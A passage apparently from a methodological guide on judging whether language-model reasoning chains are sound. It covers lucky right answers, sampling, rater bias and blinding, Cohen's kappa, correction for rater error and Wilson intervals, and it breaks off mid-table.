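Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, graded chains regardless of their answers. They gave ChatGPT pairs of sentences and asked whether the first made the second true, false or neither. Each of their 11 test sets covered one kind of inference, and they read five chains from each, 55 in total.

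| Chain | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 13 (23.6%) | 1 (1.8%) |
| Incorrect | 13 (23.6%) | 28 (50.9%) |

Chains that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning make up 23.6% of all the chains, but half of those with right answers. Only the second figure is comparable with the 22% that Kojima and colleagues found on CommonsenseQA.

In one such chain, the first sentence is "It was reported that every alien used some quarters" and the second is "Every alien used coins". The correct answer is "neither", because a report may be false. ChatGPT gave that answer, but its reason was that the second sentence does not specify the type of coin. It would have given the same reason without the words "it was reported that", and "neither" would then have been wrong.

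The count of 13 correct chains may be too high. Basmov and colleagues describe about 14.5% of all chains as clear and correct, and another 9.1% as reaching a right answer but too vague to judge. These add up to the 23.6% in the table, so about five of the 13 seem to have been vague. The one correct chain with a wrong answer seems to reflect a problem with the answer key. ChatGPT declined to infer "I don't eat chicken skin at any cost" from "I don't eat chicken skin", and Basmov and colleagues thought its reasoning made sense.

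### Why the format of the answer matters

Wei and colleagues suggested they found so few lucky answers because a word problem with a free-form answer is hard to get right by accident. They expected many more on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a language model reasons soundly to the right answer on a share *s* of questions and picks at random among *k* options on the rest. Its accuracy is *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*, and the share of its right answers that are lucky is

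((1 − *s*)/*k*) / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

| Possible answers | Lucky share if *s* = 0.6 | Lucky share if *s* = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (BoolQ, StrategyQA) | 25% | 54% |
| 4 (medical exam) | 14% | 37% |
| 5 (CommonsenseQA) | 12% | 32% |
| 1,000 (whole numbers from 0 to 999) | 0.07% | 0.2% |

The share of right answers reached by luck rises as the model gets weaker or the answer options get fewer. The rate of sound reasoning among right answers on yes-or-no questions therefore cannot be compared with the rate on free-response mathematics, even for the same model.

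The way software reads the answer can add to the problem. Kojima and colleagues took the first capital letter in the model's final line as its choice. For a question about what is likely to satisfy someone's curiosity, the chain gave support for all five options and ended with the answer "A, B, C, D, or E". The software read this as A, the correct answer. On CommonsenseQA, failure to settle on one option was the main fault in incorrect chains with right answers, so part of the 22% comes from how answers were marked rather than from lucky reasoning.

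Free-form answers give less protection against lucky guesses than the last row of the table suggests, because real models do not guess at random. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a small model answer competition problems without writing any steps and collected its 64 most probable answers to each. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the dataset. One dataset was AIME 2024, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so picking 64 of these numbers at random would include the right one 6.4% of the time.

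Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorized many of the answers during training. They looked in particular at problems where the model made what they call a miracle step, a jump to a correct result that nothing before it supports. For those problems, the right answer was among the 64 candidates 83% of the time, compared with 63% for problems where the model reached the right answer through other unsound reasoning. That fits memorization, but as they acknowledge, it is only a correlation, and the model may also have rules of thumb that narrow down the answer.

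### Right answers with unsound reasoning in newer models

Later studies found far more unsound reasoning behind right answers than Wei and colleagues did, mostly because they used harder problems. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions by two early-2025 reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to 146 competition problems that ask for a specific answer. Graduate students with competition experience judged whether every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps. Three different experts then reviewed each judgment in turn.

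| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Sound solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning (a training dataset) | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| Total | 146 | 117 | 58 |

Of the solutions, 80.1% had right answers, but the annotators judged only 39.7% of all solutions sound, and 49.6% of those with right answers. These rates mean that none of the 29 solutions with wrong answers was judged sound, so the overall rate is the accuracy multiplied by the rate among right answers. The annotators knew from an automatic check which answers were right, and this may have made them quicker to fail the others.

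None of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning. These problems typically ask for an answer and a proof that no other answer is possible, and a model can often find the answer by testing small cases. The annotators counted this approach as "solution by guess", one of their five types of error. A rater who wanted only a plausible derivation would probably have passed some of these solutions.

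In a warning about training data, the paper's text states that 57.7% of the sampled OpenMathReasoning solutions contain flaws. In its table, 57.7% is the share of right answers from that source with *sound* reasoning, so the text probably reverses the figure. By the table, the reasoning was flawed in 42% of the right answers and 46% of all the solutions from that source.

In a study by Mang and colleagues, four annotators read solutions from a model trained only on whether its final answers were correct. They sorted the faults in the reasoning that led to correct answers into six types.

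| Type of fault | Count | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchecked condition | 34 | Dividing by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 |
| Generalizing from a few cases | 21 | Testing *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming a rule for all *n* |
| Miracle step | 21 | Writing a correct value of *x* that nothing supports |
| Unproved assumption | 18 | Treating a triangle as equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters |
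| Error with no effect on the answer | 15 | Getting *x* = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value |

These counts show which faults were common among unsound solutions with right answers, but not how common such solutions are, because the table excludes sound solutions.

One printed solution contains three of the types. The problem is to find every pair of functions *f* and *g* that satisfies a given equation. After trying two pairs that fail, the model tries *f*(*n*) = *n* and *g*(*n*) = 1, which is the correct answer, without explaining where this pair came from. It checks the pair only for *n* = 1. While arguing that there are no other solutions, it confuses applying *f* twice with squaring.

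Mang and colleagues also tested leading models of 2025, but on 32 selected questions. The small model had answered each question correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but all its correct answers had come from unsound reasoning.

| Model | Unsound among right answers |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 4 of 29 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 27 (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| o4-mini | 12 of 25 (48%) |

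The questions were chosen because they are easy to get right with bad reasoning, so these percentages don't generalize to competition problems in general. They do show that the stronger models sometimes had the same weakness on the same questions.

A related bias arises when researchers sample a model repeatedly until it gets a right answer and then grade that chain. If the model rarely solves the problem properly, most of its right answers will be lucky, so researchers will tend to collect lucky chains. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the small model got at least one right answer on about 58% of the AIME 2024 problems, but at least one right answer with reasoning that a machine grader accepted on only 27%.

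When Mang and colleagues retrained the same base model with rewards for sound reasoning, miracle steps in solutions with right answers fell from 175 to 50. Errors that had no effect on the answer rose from 67 to 118, which they attribute to longer and more detailed solutions. Counting these harmless errors therefore makes the improvement look smaller.

Results from 2026 also vary with problem difficulty and the strictness of the rule. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, 24 of 154 right answers (16%) had at least one false step, but only two lacked a proper argument. Ren and colleagues flagged 8% to 44% of right answers to very hard questions as shortcuts, some of which were logically sound. On ReasoningMath-Plus, 6.6% of right answers had very low scores, so at least that share contained a failed step. These studies counted different faults, and none of their figures would be a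 safe guide to a new model or dataset.

### The BoolQ mismatch

How to interpret the SR-FoT ratings depends on how the chains were sampled. On BoolQ, Wan and colleagues rated 48 of 50 SR-FoT chains (96%) rigorous, but the method's answer accuracy on the full dataset was 81.7%. If a rigorous chain must end in the right answer, the rigor rate can't exceed the accuracy, so a random sample of 50 should contain at most about 41 rigorous chains on average.

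A sample can be lucky, and the binomial formula gives the probability. If each chain has probability *p* of a right answer, the probability that exactly *k* of 50 are right is

C(50, *k*) × *p*<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>50 − *k*</sup>,

where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* chains from 50. At least 48 of the chains must have right answers for 48 to be rigorous.

| Right answers of 50 | Calculation | Probability |
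| --- | --- | --- |
| 48 | 1,225 × 0.817<sup>48</sup> × 0.183<sup>2</sup> | 0.00251 |
| 49 | 50 × 0.817<sup>49</sup> × 0.183 | 0.00046 |
| 50 | 0.817<sup>50</sup> | 0.00004 |
| 48 or more | Sum | 0.0030 |

The result is 0.3%, or about one sample in 330. It is an upper limit because it assumes that every chain with a right answer is also rigorous.

There are several possible explanations, and the paper does not contain enough information to decide between them.

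- **Right answers only.** Wan and colleagues may have drawn their random cases from the questions that the method answered correctly. The 96% would then be a rate among right answers, and the rate for all outputs would be about 0.817 × 0.96, or 78%, if no chain with a wrong answer was rigorous.
- **Disputed reference answers.** A sound chain counts as wrong if the answer key is faulty or the software misreads the answer. In a typical sample, about nine of the 50 answers would be marked wrong, and about seven of those nine chains would have to be sound. That would mean that about 14% of all answers were wrongly marked.
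- **A lenient rule.** The raters may have judged only the steps and ignored the final answer, or passed any chain that read plausibly. The written definition covers the steps up to "obtaining the final answer", which does not clearly include the answer itself.
- **Chance.** An event with a probability of 0.3% does sometimes happen. The rigor table also has six rates, and this one attracts attention because it is the most extreme. If each had a 0.3% chance of being this far out of line, the chance that at least one would be is just under 2%.

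The explanations can also combine. If 5% of all answers were sound but wrongly marked, the ceiling on the rigor rate would rise to 86.7%, and a random sample would reach 48 about 3% of the time.

The other five rates don't raise the same problem. For example, ordinary chains on BoolQ had a rigor rate of 80% and an accuracy of 79.4%. A random sample could produce this, but only if nearly every chain with a right answer was rigorous, which would be surprising on yes-or-no questions. A list of the graded questions, with each chain's final answer and the reference answer, would probably settle the matter in minutes.

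### Drawing the sample

The safest default is a random sample of all outputs, drawn after the model has answered every question and before anyone has read the chains. The researchers put the question numbers in a fixed order and have a program pick from them. The program starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed, program and list always produce the same selection, so recording the seed lets other people check the draw. The team should also choose the seed in advance, so that they can't try several and keep the sample they like best.

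If the model has answered each question several times, the program should first pick the questions and then one chain for each. Fifty chains from ten questions contain much less information than fifty chains from fifty questions.

A small random sample may by chance contain too few hard questions. To prevent this, researchers can divide the questions into groups, called strata, and sample from each. ScienceQA, for example, sorts its questions by school grade. As with right and wrong answers, the result for each stratum needs to be weighted by its share of all the questions. Suppose 70% of the questions are easy and 30% are hard, and raters grade 25 chains from each group. If 24 of the easy ones and 15 of the hard ones pass, the rigor rate is 0.7 × 0.96 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 85%. The unweighted rate is 39 out of 50, or 78%.

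Researchers can also stratify the sample by whether each chain's answer is right or wrong. If the rule gives every wrong answer a failing grade, raters should spend most of their time on chains with right answers, but it is still worth reading some with wrong answers to look for errors in the answer key. Raters who find such an error should report it and leave the chain in the sample.

Chains that are hard to grade should also stay in the sample. Mang and colleagues dropped five problems from their human evaluation, one because it needed a diagram and four because the annotators found them too hard or could not be sure what the solution meant. This is understandable in a study that catalogs types of fault, but it would bias a rigor rate, because chains that raters can't follow are more likely to be unsound. Replacing them with easier ones has the same effect and is harder for readers to detect.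 It is better to record the hard cases as undecided and report the rate as a range. If 40 of 50 chains pass, five fail and five are undecided, the rate is between 80% and 90%, whereas dropping the undecided five would give 89%.

Finally, the researchers should publish the list of graded items, with the question number, full chain, model's final answer, reference answer, stratum and verdict for each. Readers can then calculate the rate for any of the three frames, provided the sample contains both right and wrong answers.

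## Organising the raters and measuring their agreement

Publishing the graded chains lets others check the verdicts, but the verdicts still depend on who read the chains and under what conditions. Even careful readers accept bad steps, and some of the conditions that make this likely are well known. Researchers can guard against several of them by controlling what raters see. They can also measure how often raters disagree and, with more work, how often raters are wrong.

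### Why raters accept bad steps

People judge an argument more leniently when they already believe its conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students short passages and asked whether a conclusion followed from them. In one invalid argument, the premises are that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and the conclusion is that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because both premises could hold even if every addictive thing were a cigarette.

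The table shows how often participants in the three experiments accepted each kind of argument.

| Experiment | Participants | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24 | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 | 64 | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 | 32 | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In the first experiment, participants accepted believable conclusions equally often whether the arguments were valid or invalid. The instructions for the third experiment put more stress on logical necessity and told participants twice to answer yes only if the conclusion followed from the passage. Participants still accepted two thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, so a firmly worded rubric probably won't remove the bias.

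Training may not remove it either. *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias* reports an experiment with the argument that all flowers fade, all roses fade, and therefore all roses are flowers. Only 4% of 50 untrained participants and 10% of 80 trained ones correctly said that the conclusion does not follow, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, reanalyzed 22 studies with 993 participants and found that people were readier to accept both valid and invalid arguments when the conclusions were believable. Overall, believability did not change how well people could tell valid arguments from invalid ones, though the effect seemed to vary with their reasoning ability. The 1983 results, by contrast, seem to show that people reason worse about conclusions they believe. A rater with the bias found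 in the 2018 reanalysis would pass more chains with believable conclusions, both sound and unsound.

Agreeing with a model's answer has a similar effect. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied chains in which a model used a picture and a short description of a social situation to judge whether the behavior was morally acceptable. They planted an error in most of the chains by removing a necessary step, contradicting an earlier statement or inventing a detail. Then 800 crowd workers each read one chain and answered whether its reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The model's verdict matched the dataset's label in half the cases.

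| Planted error | Readers who reported an error | When the verdict was right | When the verdict was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

Readers missed more errors when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong they reported far more errors in chains that had none. For contradictions, the gap in reporting rates between flawed and clean chains was 51 percentage points with a right verdict and 55 with a wrong one, and the gaps for the other errors were also similar. A wrong verdict therefore seems to have made readers more willing to report errors but not much better at detecting them, much as belief did in the reanalysis by Trippas and colleagues.

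Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice, presumably because they leave no faulty sentence to find. Park and colleagues point out that some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to state. Some apparent misses could then be reasonable judgments about what a chain may leave out.

A chain's wording also affects how often readers report errors. Park and colleagues gave each chain a hedged, neutral or confident tone by changing words such as "might" and "definitely". Readers reported errors in 50.4% of hedged chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. These averages are so low that they must include chains without errors, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. Fluent prose may also make a bad step easier to accept, but the experiment varied only how certain the chains sounded.

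Each participant read a single chain, so fatigue can't explain these results. Fatigue is an additional problem for a rater who has to grade fifty chains in a row and may stop redoing the calculations after the first twenty.

### A rating procedure

**Choosing raters.** Raters need to know the subject well enough to notice what a chain leaves out. Someone who doesn't know a theorem's conditions won't notice when a proof leaves one unchecked. For *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) recruited three senior law students who had extensive training in the case law of the European Court of Human Rights and worked under an expert's supervision. Questions like those in BoolQ need less expertise, but a short test on chains with known faults is still a sensible way to screen candidates. The inventors of a prompting method are a poor choice for comparing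 it with a rival, even if they are well qualified.

**Piloting the rubric.** A pilot shows where the rubric is unclear while the team can still change it. For *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) first had two expert annotators read about 100 chains and revise a list of reasoning errors as they found new kinds. Pilot chains should stay out of the main sample because the raters have already discussed them and the team has fitted the rubric to them.

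A pilot can also reveal faults elsewhere in a study, as it did in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026). Jia and Mu replaced one step of a correct chain with an error, had the model continue from there, and recorded whether it ignored the error, corrected it or followed it to a wrong answer. In a pilot with 200 continuations, a human annotator often disagreed with the automatic labels on one set of hard reasoning tasks, so they included extra cases of this kind in the main study of 500. There, the annotators overturned 18 "wrong answer" labels, all because the software had misread a correct answer.

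**Hiding the source and the outcome.** *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether models keep reasoning when told not to, provides a good example to follow. Its five annotators saw only the question and the text the model wrote before its answer. They did not see the text's dataset, model or prompting mode, the final answer, whether it was right, or any automatic scores.

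Some evidence suggests that hiding the final answer helps with belief bias. Lambell, Evans and Handley report in *Belief bias, logical reasoning and presentation order on the syllogistic evaluation task* that participants in the 1983 experiments who referred to the conclusion first were more influenced by belief, while those who began with the premises reasoned better. This is only a correlation, but hiding the answer at least makes it harder to start from it.

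Ovalle and colleagues removed the final answer from each chain and asked raters which of the original options the reasoning supported, with "inconclusive" as another choice. A rater who picked a different option from the model thought the chain did not support the model's answer.

Even when the model's answer is hidden, the rater may infer it from earlier steps or work it out independently. Hiding it also prevents the rater from judging the last inference. One solution is to rate each chain in two passes. The rater first records verdicts on all the steps before the answer, and can't change them later. The rating form then reveals the model's answer, and the rater judges only whether it follows. The reference answer stays hidden until both passes are complete. On very hard problems, raters may need an official solution from the start, as the *Hard2Verify* annotators had, and the paper should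 then state that the raters knew the right answer.

Hiding the prompting method is harder because an SR-FoT chain always explains the question and later asks another one, a pattern raters would soon recognize. Software can at least remove stage labels and number the steps of both methods in the same way, without changing any other words. After the rating, researchers can ask raters to guess which method produced each chain. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed and the researchers need to report that.

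The order of the chains also matters. Raina and colleagues showed their raters two responses to the same case side by side, in random order, and acknowledged that each response might affect the other's score. For a yes-or-no rigor verdict, it is better to show chains one at a time and keep those for the same question well apart. A random order also spreads the effects of fatigue over both methods. Repeating a few chains late in the work shows whether the raters' standards have drifted.

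**Rating independently.** At least two people should read every chain, without consulting each other. Jia and Mu gave each of two annotators a separately shuffled file with the automatic labels removed, and allowed no discussion until both had returned their files. With separate shuffling, annotators who grow careless toward the end do so on different chains.

**Recording the fault.** For each failed chain, the rater writes down the first faulty step and why it fails. Lei and colleagues similarly had annotators copy out the words that supported each label. Without this record, two raters who fail a chain for different reasons may appear to agree. If one fails the market-stall chain because 480 + 210 is not 680 and the other because of an imagined mistake in the cost of the jars, both verdicts are "fail", but only one rater has found the error.

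**Settling disagreements.** Raters can settle a disagreement by discussion, or leave the decision to a third person, who should not know which rater gave which verdict. Yeadon and colleagues took this precaution in their physics study. Researchers have to keep the original verdicts, because agreement after discussion shows only that people can reach a compromise.

Park and colleagues followed this rule when they checked that their unaltered chains were clean. Annotators reviewed all 800 chains, each of which had to meet four yes-or-no criteria: no missing step, no contradiction, no invented detail, and a coherent progression to the verdict. The annotators worked independently, without knowing how the experiment would use each chain, and the team calculated their agreement before any discussion. The annotators were the paper's authors, but this is less of a concern here than in a comparison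 of methods, because they had no method to favor.

### Ties and the direction they lean

Jia and Mu's annotators disagreed on only 13 of the 500 continuations. In 12 of these, one annotator thought the model had ignored the planted error and the other thought it had corrected it. Jia and Mu settled all 12 in favor of whichever annotator agreed with the paper's own label. They excluded the 13th because one annotator thought the model had given no final answer.

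The exercise was meant to check the paper's labels against human judgment, so this rule favored the paper. The settled human labels matched the paper's labels 76.0% of the time. Leaving out the 12 ties lowers this to 75.4%, and settling them all the other way would lower it to about 73.5%. Jia and Mu disclosed the rule, its direction and the result without the ties, so readers can see that the rule made little difference.

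Ties can matter much more for a rigor rate. Suppose two raters read 50 chains, disagree on five, and both pass 44 of the other 45. The rate is 88% if all five disputed chains fail and 98% if they all pass. This 10-point range is wider than the gaps of 6 and 4 points that Wan and colleagues found on ScienceQA and StrategyQA. A team without a third rater should choose a tie-breaking rule before seeing the verdicts, preferably one that works against its own claim, and should also report the range.

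### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of chains on which two raters give the same verdict. The full results for the 50 chains in the last example might look like this.

| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Rater A passes** | 44 | 3 | 47 |
| **Rater A fails** | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | 46 | 4 | 50 |

The raters agree on 44 + 1 = 45 chains, or 90%. But two people who pass almost everything will agree on most chains even if they never read them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how often raters with the same pass rates would agree if their verdicts were unrelated. Rater A passes 94% of the chains and rater B passes 92%, so the agreement expected by chance is

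0.94 × 0.92 + 0.06 × 0.08 = 0.87.

The first product is the probability that both pass a chain and the second is the probability that both fail it. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.8696) / (1 − 0.8696) = 0.23.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

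Kappa is low here because nearly all the chains pass, which raises chance agreement to 87%. The five disagreements account for 10 of the remaining 13 percentage points. If the raters again split 3 and 2 on five chains, but both passed 23 and both failed 22, percent agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.80.

Kappa is also unstable when there are few failures. If rater A changed a single verdict, so that both raters failed two chains and disagreed on four, kappa would double from 0.23 to 0.46. Researchers should therefore never report it alone. The four counts in the table are the most useful addition, because readers can calculate the other agreement statistics from them.

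Agreement can also be calculated separately for passes and failures. Of the 93 passing verdicts, 88 are on chains that the other rater also passed, so agreement on passes is 95%. There are only seven failing verdicts, and two of them are on the same chain, so agreement on failures is 29%. The raters usually agree when passing a chain, but when one finds a fault, the other usually doesn't. This is worrying because a rigor rating depends on finding faults.

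High agreement doesn't show that raters are right, either. In the first experiment by Evans and colleagues, 92% of participants accepted the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Two people drawn at random from such a group would agree about 85% of the time, almost always on the wrong verdict.

### Comparing published values

Published kappas for judgments about reasoning range from near zero to near one. In the table, chance agreement is derived from the other two figures. The value for Raina and colleagues is Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters.

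| Study | What raters judged | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raina and colleagues | Whether a step of a legal test was present | 97% | 96% | 0.14 |
| Ovalle and colleagues | Whether the reasoning was logically coherent | 69.7% | 50% | 0.39 |
| Ovalle and colleagues | Whether the chain contained enough information | 79% | 55% | 0.53 |
| Ovalle and colleagues | Which answer the reasoning supported | 80% | 33% | 0.70 |
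| Park and colleagues | Whether a chain was clean | 96.6% | 74% | 0.87 |
| Jia and Mu | How the model responded to a planted error | 97.4% | 64% | 0.93 |

The first and fifth rows have nearly the same percent agreement but very different kappas. In the court study, the law students checked whether GPT-5.4 had covered each of four steps in deciding whether a state had violated freedom of expression, such as whether the restriction had a basis in law. GPT-5.4 nearly always covered them. In the study by Park and colleagues, a chance agreement of 74% implies that each annotator initially marked about 15% of the chains as failing, if the figures refer to the overall verdict. That is enough failures to show whether two people find the same faults.

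Raina and colleagues call their low kappa a known artifact of ratings clustered at the top of the scale, and conclude that agreement was strong. They are right about the arithmetic, and the study shows that the students agree when a step is present, but it contains almost no evidence that they can agree when one is absent. The students split on 11 of 240 items. The kappa implies that only 13 of the 720 individual ratings were "absent", and all 13 must have been on those 11 items. The three students therefore never all agreed that a step was missing.

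The kappa of 0.39 for logical coherence can't be explained in the same way, since chance agreement was only 50%. The raters disagreed on three chains in ten. This judgment is the closest in the table to a rigor verdict, and "logically coherent" leaves as much to the rater's judgment as "logically progressive" does in the SR-FoT definition. The study collected only 72 annotations, and machine translation of the chains written in other languages may have made some of the reasoning less clear. But the same raters agreed much better when they were asked which answer the reasoning supported, which suggests that a specific question helps raters agree.

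Raters also agree more when the question is easy. Lei and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure for several raters. They report 0.95 on whether a text contained an explicit inference and 0.87 on a finer choice of five labels. An inference counted even if it was wrong, so the annotators didn't have to judge soundness. Jia and Mu's annotators agreed on every case when asked only whether the model had followed the error to a wrong answer, which required little more than checking the final answer.

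The agreement figure also depends on which items are included. Lei and colleagues calculated alpha on the 402 texts that people had read, leaving out 198 outputs that were labelled automatically because they had no text before the answer. A rigor study should likewise exclude chains that fail automatically because of a wrong answer.

No single kappa threshold therefore suits every study. A kappa of 0.23 may occur despite good agreement if the sample has almost no failures, and a kappa of 0.9 may come from a question that barely tests reasoning. The uncorrected 90.7% agreement in *PHANTOM RECALL* could correspond to either value. If the raters for Wan and colleagues passed as many chains as the published rates suggest, even a good pair of raters would probably have had a modest kappa on BoolQ.

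### How rater error shifts the rigor rate

Two kinds of mistake distort a rigor rate. Raters may fail a rigorous chain or pass an unsound one, and the share of unsound chains that they pass is the false pass rate. The observed rigor rate combines correct passes and false passes:

observed rate = true rate × share of rigorous chains passed + (1 − true rate) × false pass rate.

Suppose that raters pass 95% of rigorous chains and 30% of unsound ones.

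| True rigor rate | Correct passes | False passes | Observed rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.855 | 0.030 | 0.885 |
| 0.80 | 0.760 | 0.060 | 0.820 |
| 0.40 | 0.380 | 0.180 | 0.560 |
| 0.20 | 0.190 | 0.240 | 0.430 |

The observed rate is slightly too low for a method with a true rate of 0.90 and slightly too high for one with a true rate of 0.80, so a true gap of 10 percentage points shrinks to 6.5. The observed gap equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between the two pass rates, here 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65. The error in the observed rate is much larger for a weak model. A model that reasons rigorously only 20% of the time appears to do so 43% of the time, and more than half of its passes are mistakes.

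If both error rates are known, the formula can be turned around:

true rate = (observed rate − false pass rate) / (share of rigorous chains passed − false pass rate).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction for machine graders and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. The correction works for any grader that gives yes-or-no verdicts, including a person.

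Under the same assumed error rates, the correction widens the gap in the SR-FoT comparison, changing the overall rates from 90.0% for SR-FoT and 81.3% for ordinary prompting to about 92% and 79%. Rater error that affected both methods equally would therefore have made SR-FoT's advantage look smaller than it was, although unequal leniency toward the two methods could have made it look larger. The 96% rate on BoolQ can't be corrected with these numbers, because raters who pass only 95% of rigorous chains should not pass more than 95% of all chains on average. Either the raters were more lenient than assumed, or the rate in this sample was high by chance.

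### Planting known errors

The formula is useful only if we know how often the raters are wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both error rates on a calibration set, a set of items with known labels. For a rigor study, experts can carefully confirm that a group of chains is sound, and the researchers can then plant errors in half of them and leave the rest unaltered.

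The planted errors in the study by Park and colleagues are a good template. For each chain, a language model first identified sentences that the verdict depended on. The team then made one small change:

- To create a missing step, they deleted such a sentence and smoothed the transition.
- To create a contradiction, they rewrote the sentence to deny its original claim.
- To create an invented detail, they added something plausible that neither the picture nor the text supported.

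A model then checked that each edited chain contained the intended error and no other kind, and the team redid any edit that failed. Two annotators reviewed 120 of the edited chains and found the intended error in 95.8% and an unintended one in 3.3%. These checks matter because a second, accidental error would make it too easy for raters to spot that a chain was flawed, and an edit that left the reasoning sound would count against raters who correctly passed it.

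Raters receive the planted chains mixed in with the real ones. They may know that some chains are planted but not which ones, and no rater should see both the original and the altered version of a chain. If raters pass 6 of 20 planted chains, the estimated false pass rate is 30%. The planted chains don't count toward the rigor rate.

The estimated false pass rate depends on which errors the researchers plant. In the study by Park and colleagues, crowd workers failed to flag 61% of missing steps, 31% of contradictions and 34% of invented details. With equal numbers of each, the false pass rate is 42%. If 60% of the errors are missing steps and the rest are evenly divided, it is 49%. An even mix would probably make the estimate too low, because missing steps were the most common error when the team used GPT-5.2 to examine unaltered chains from six models, including GPT-5.2 itself. Natural errors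 may also be subtler than planted ones, which would also make the estimate too low.

These readers also show how much poor raters can shrink the measured difference between methods. Their acceptance rate was 84.5% for clean chains and only 24 percentage points lower for chains with missing steps. If all unsound chains had missing steps, a true gap of 10 points between two methods' shares of sound chains would appear as 2.4 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable in this situation. Each percentage point of chance variation in the observed rate would change the corrected rate by about four points.

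Small calibration sets leave the corrected rigor rate uncertain, even with better raters. If raters pass six of 20 non-rigorous chains, the estimated false pass rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. With an observed rigor rate of 82% and raters who pass 95% of rigorous chains, the corrected rate could then be anywhere from about 70% to 84%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to carry this uncertainty into the final result. The study used a machine grader to decide whether pairs of points from different peer reviews were similar. The grader correctly identified 61 of 70 pairs known to be similar and 91 of 94 known to be dissimilar. To calculate a margin of error, the researchers repeated the correction for grader error 10,000 times, each time with a new sample of papers and slightly different error rates consistent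 with those counts.

They also had to assume that the grader made mistakes at the same rate on all 65,704 pairs, although the calibration set contained no pairs in which people had written both reviews. A rigor study makes the same assumption if it plants errors only in chains from one of two prompting methods and then corrects the rates for both methods. It is safer to plant equal numbers of errors in each method's chains and estimate the error rates separately, though this halves the number of planted chains used for each estimate. Because the corrected rates depend on these assumptions, researchers should report them alongside the uncorrected rates, with the number of planted chains of each kind and how many the raters passed.

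## Testing whether a difference in rigor rates could be chance

A rigor rate based on 50 chains would probably be a little different for another 50, even with the same model and prompt, so two equally rigorous methods will rarely get identical rates. Wan and colleagues give no measure of this variation, so the intervals, p-values and sample sizes given below for SR-FoT are new calculations from their published counts. These calculations assume every verdict is correct, so rater error would add to the uncertainty.

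### The range around a single rate

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook formula for a rate *p* among *n* chains is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the averages of large samples approximately follow a bell curve. SR-FoT got 48 passes out of 50 on BoolQ, which gives an interval from 91% to 101%, even though a rate can't exceed 100%. If all 50 had passed, the interval would have zero width.

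Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals captured the true rate only 92.5% of the time. For a single rate, they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

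where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that would make the observed rate unsurprising. It can't extend below 0 or above 1, and its center lies closer to 0.5 than the observed rate does. For SR-FoT on BoolQ, the formula gives (0.998 ± 0.067)/1.077, or 0.87 to 0.99.

| Dataset | SR-FoT rate | 95% interval | Ordinary rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
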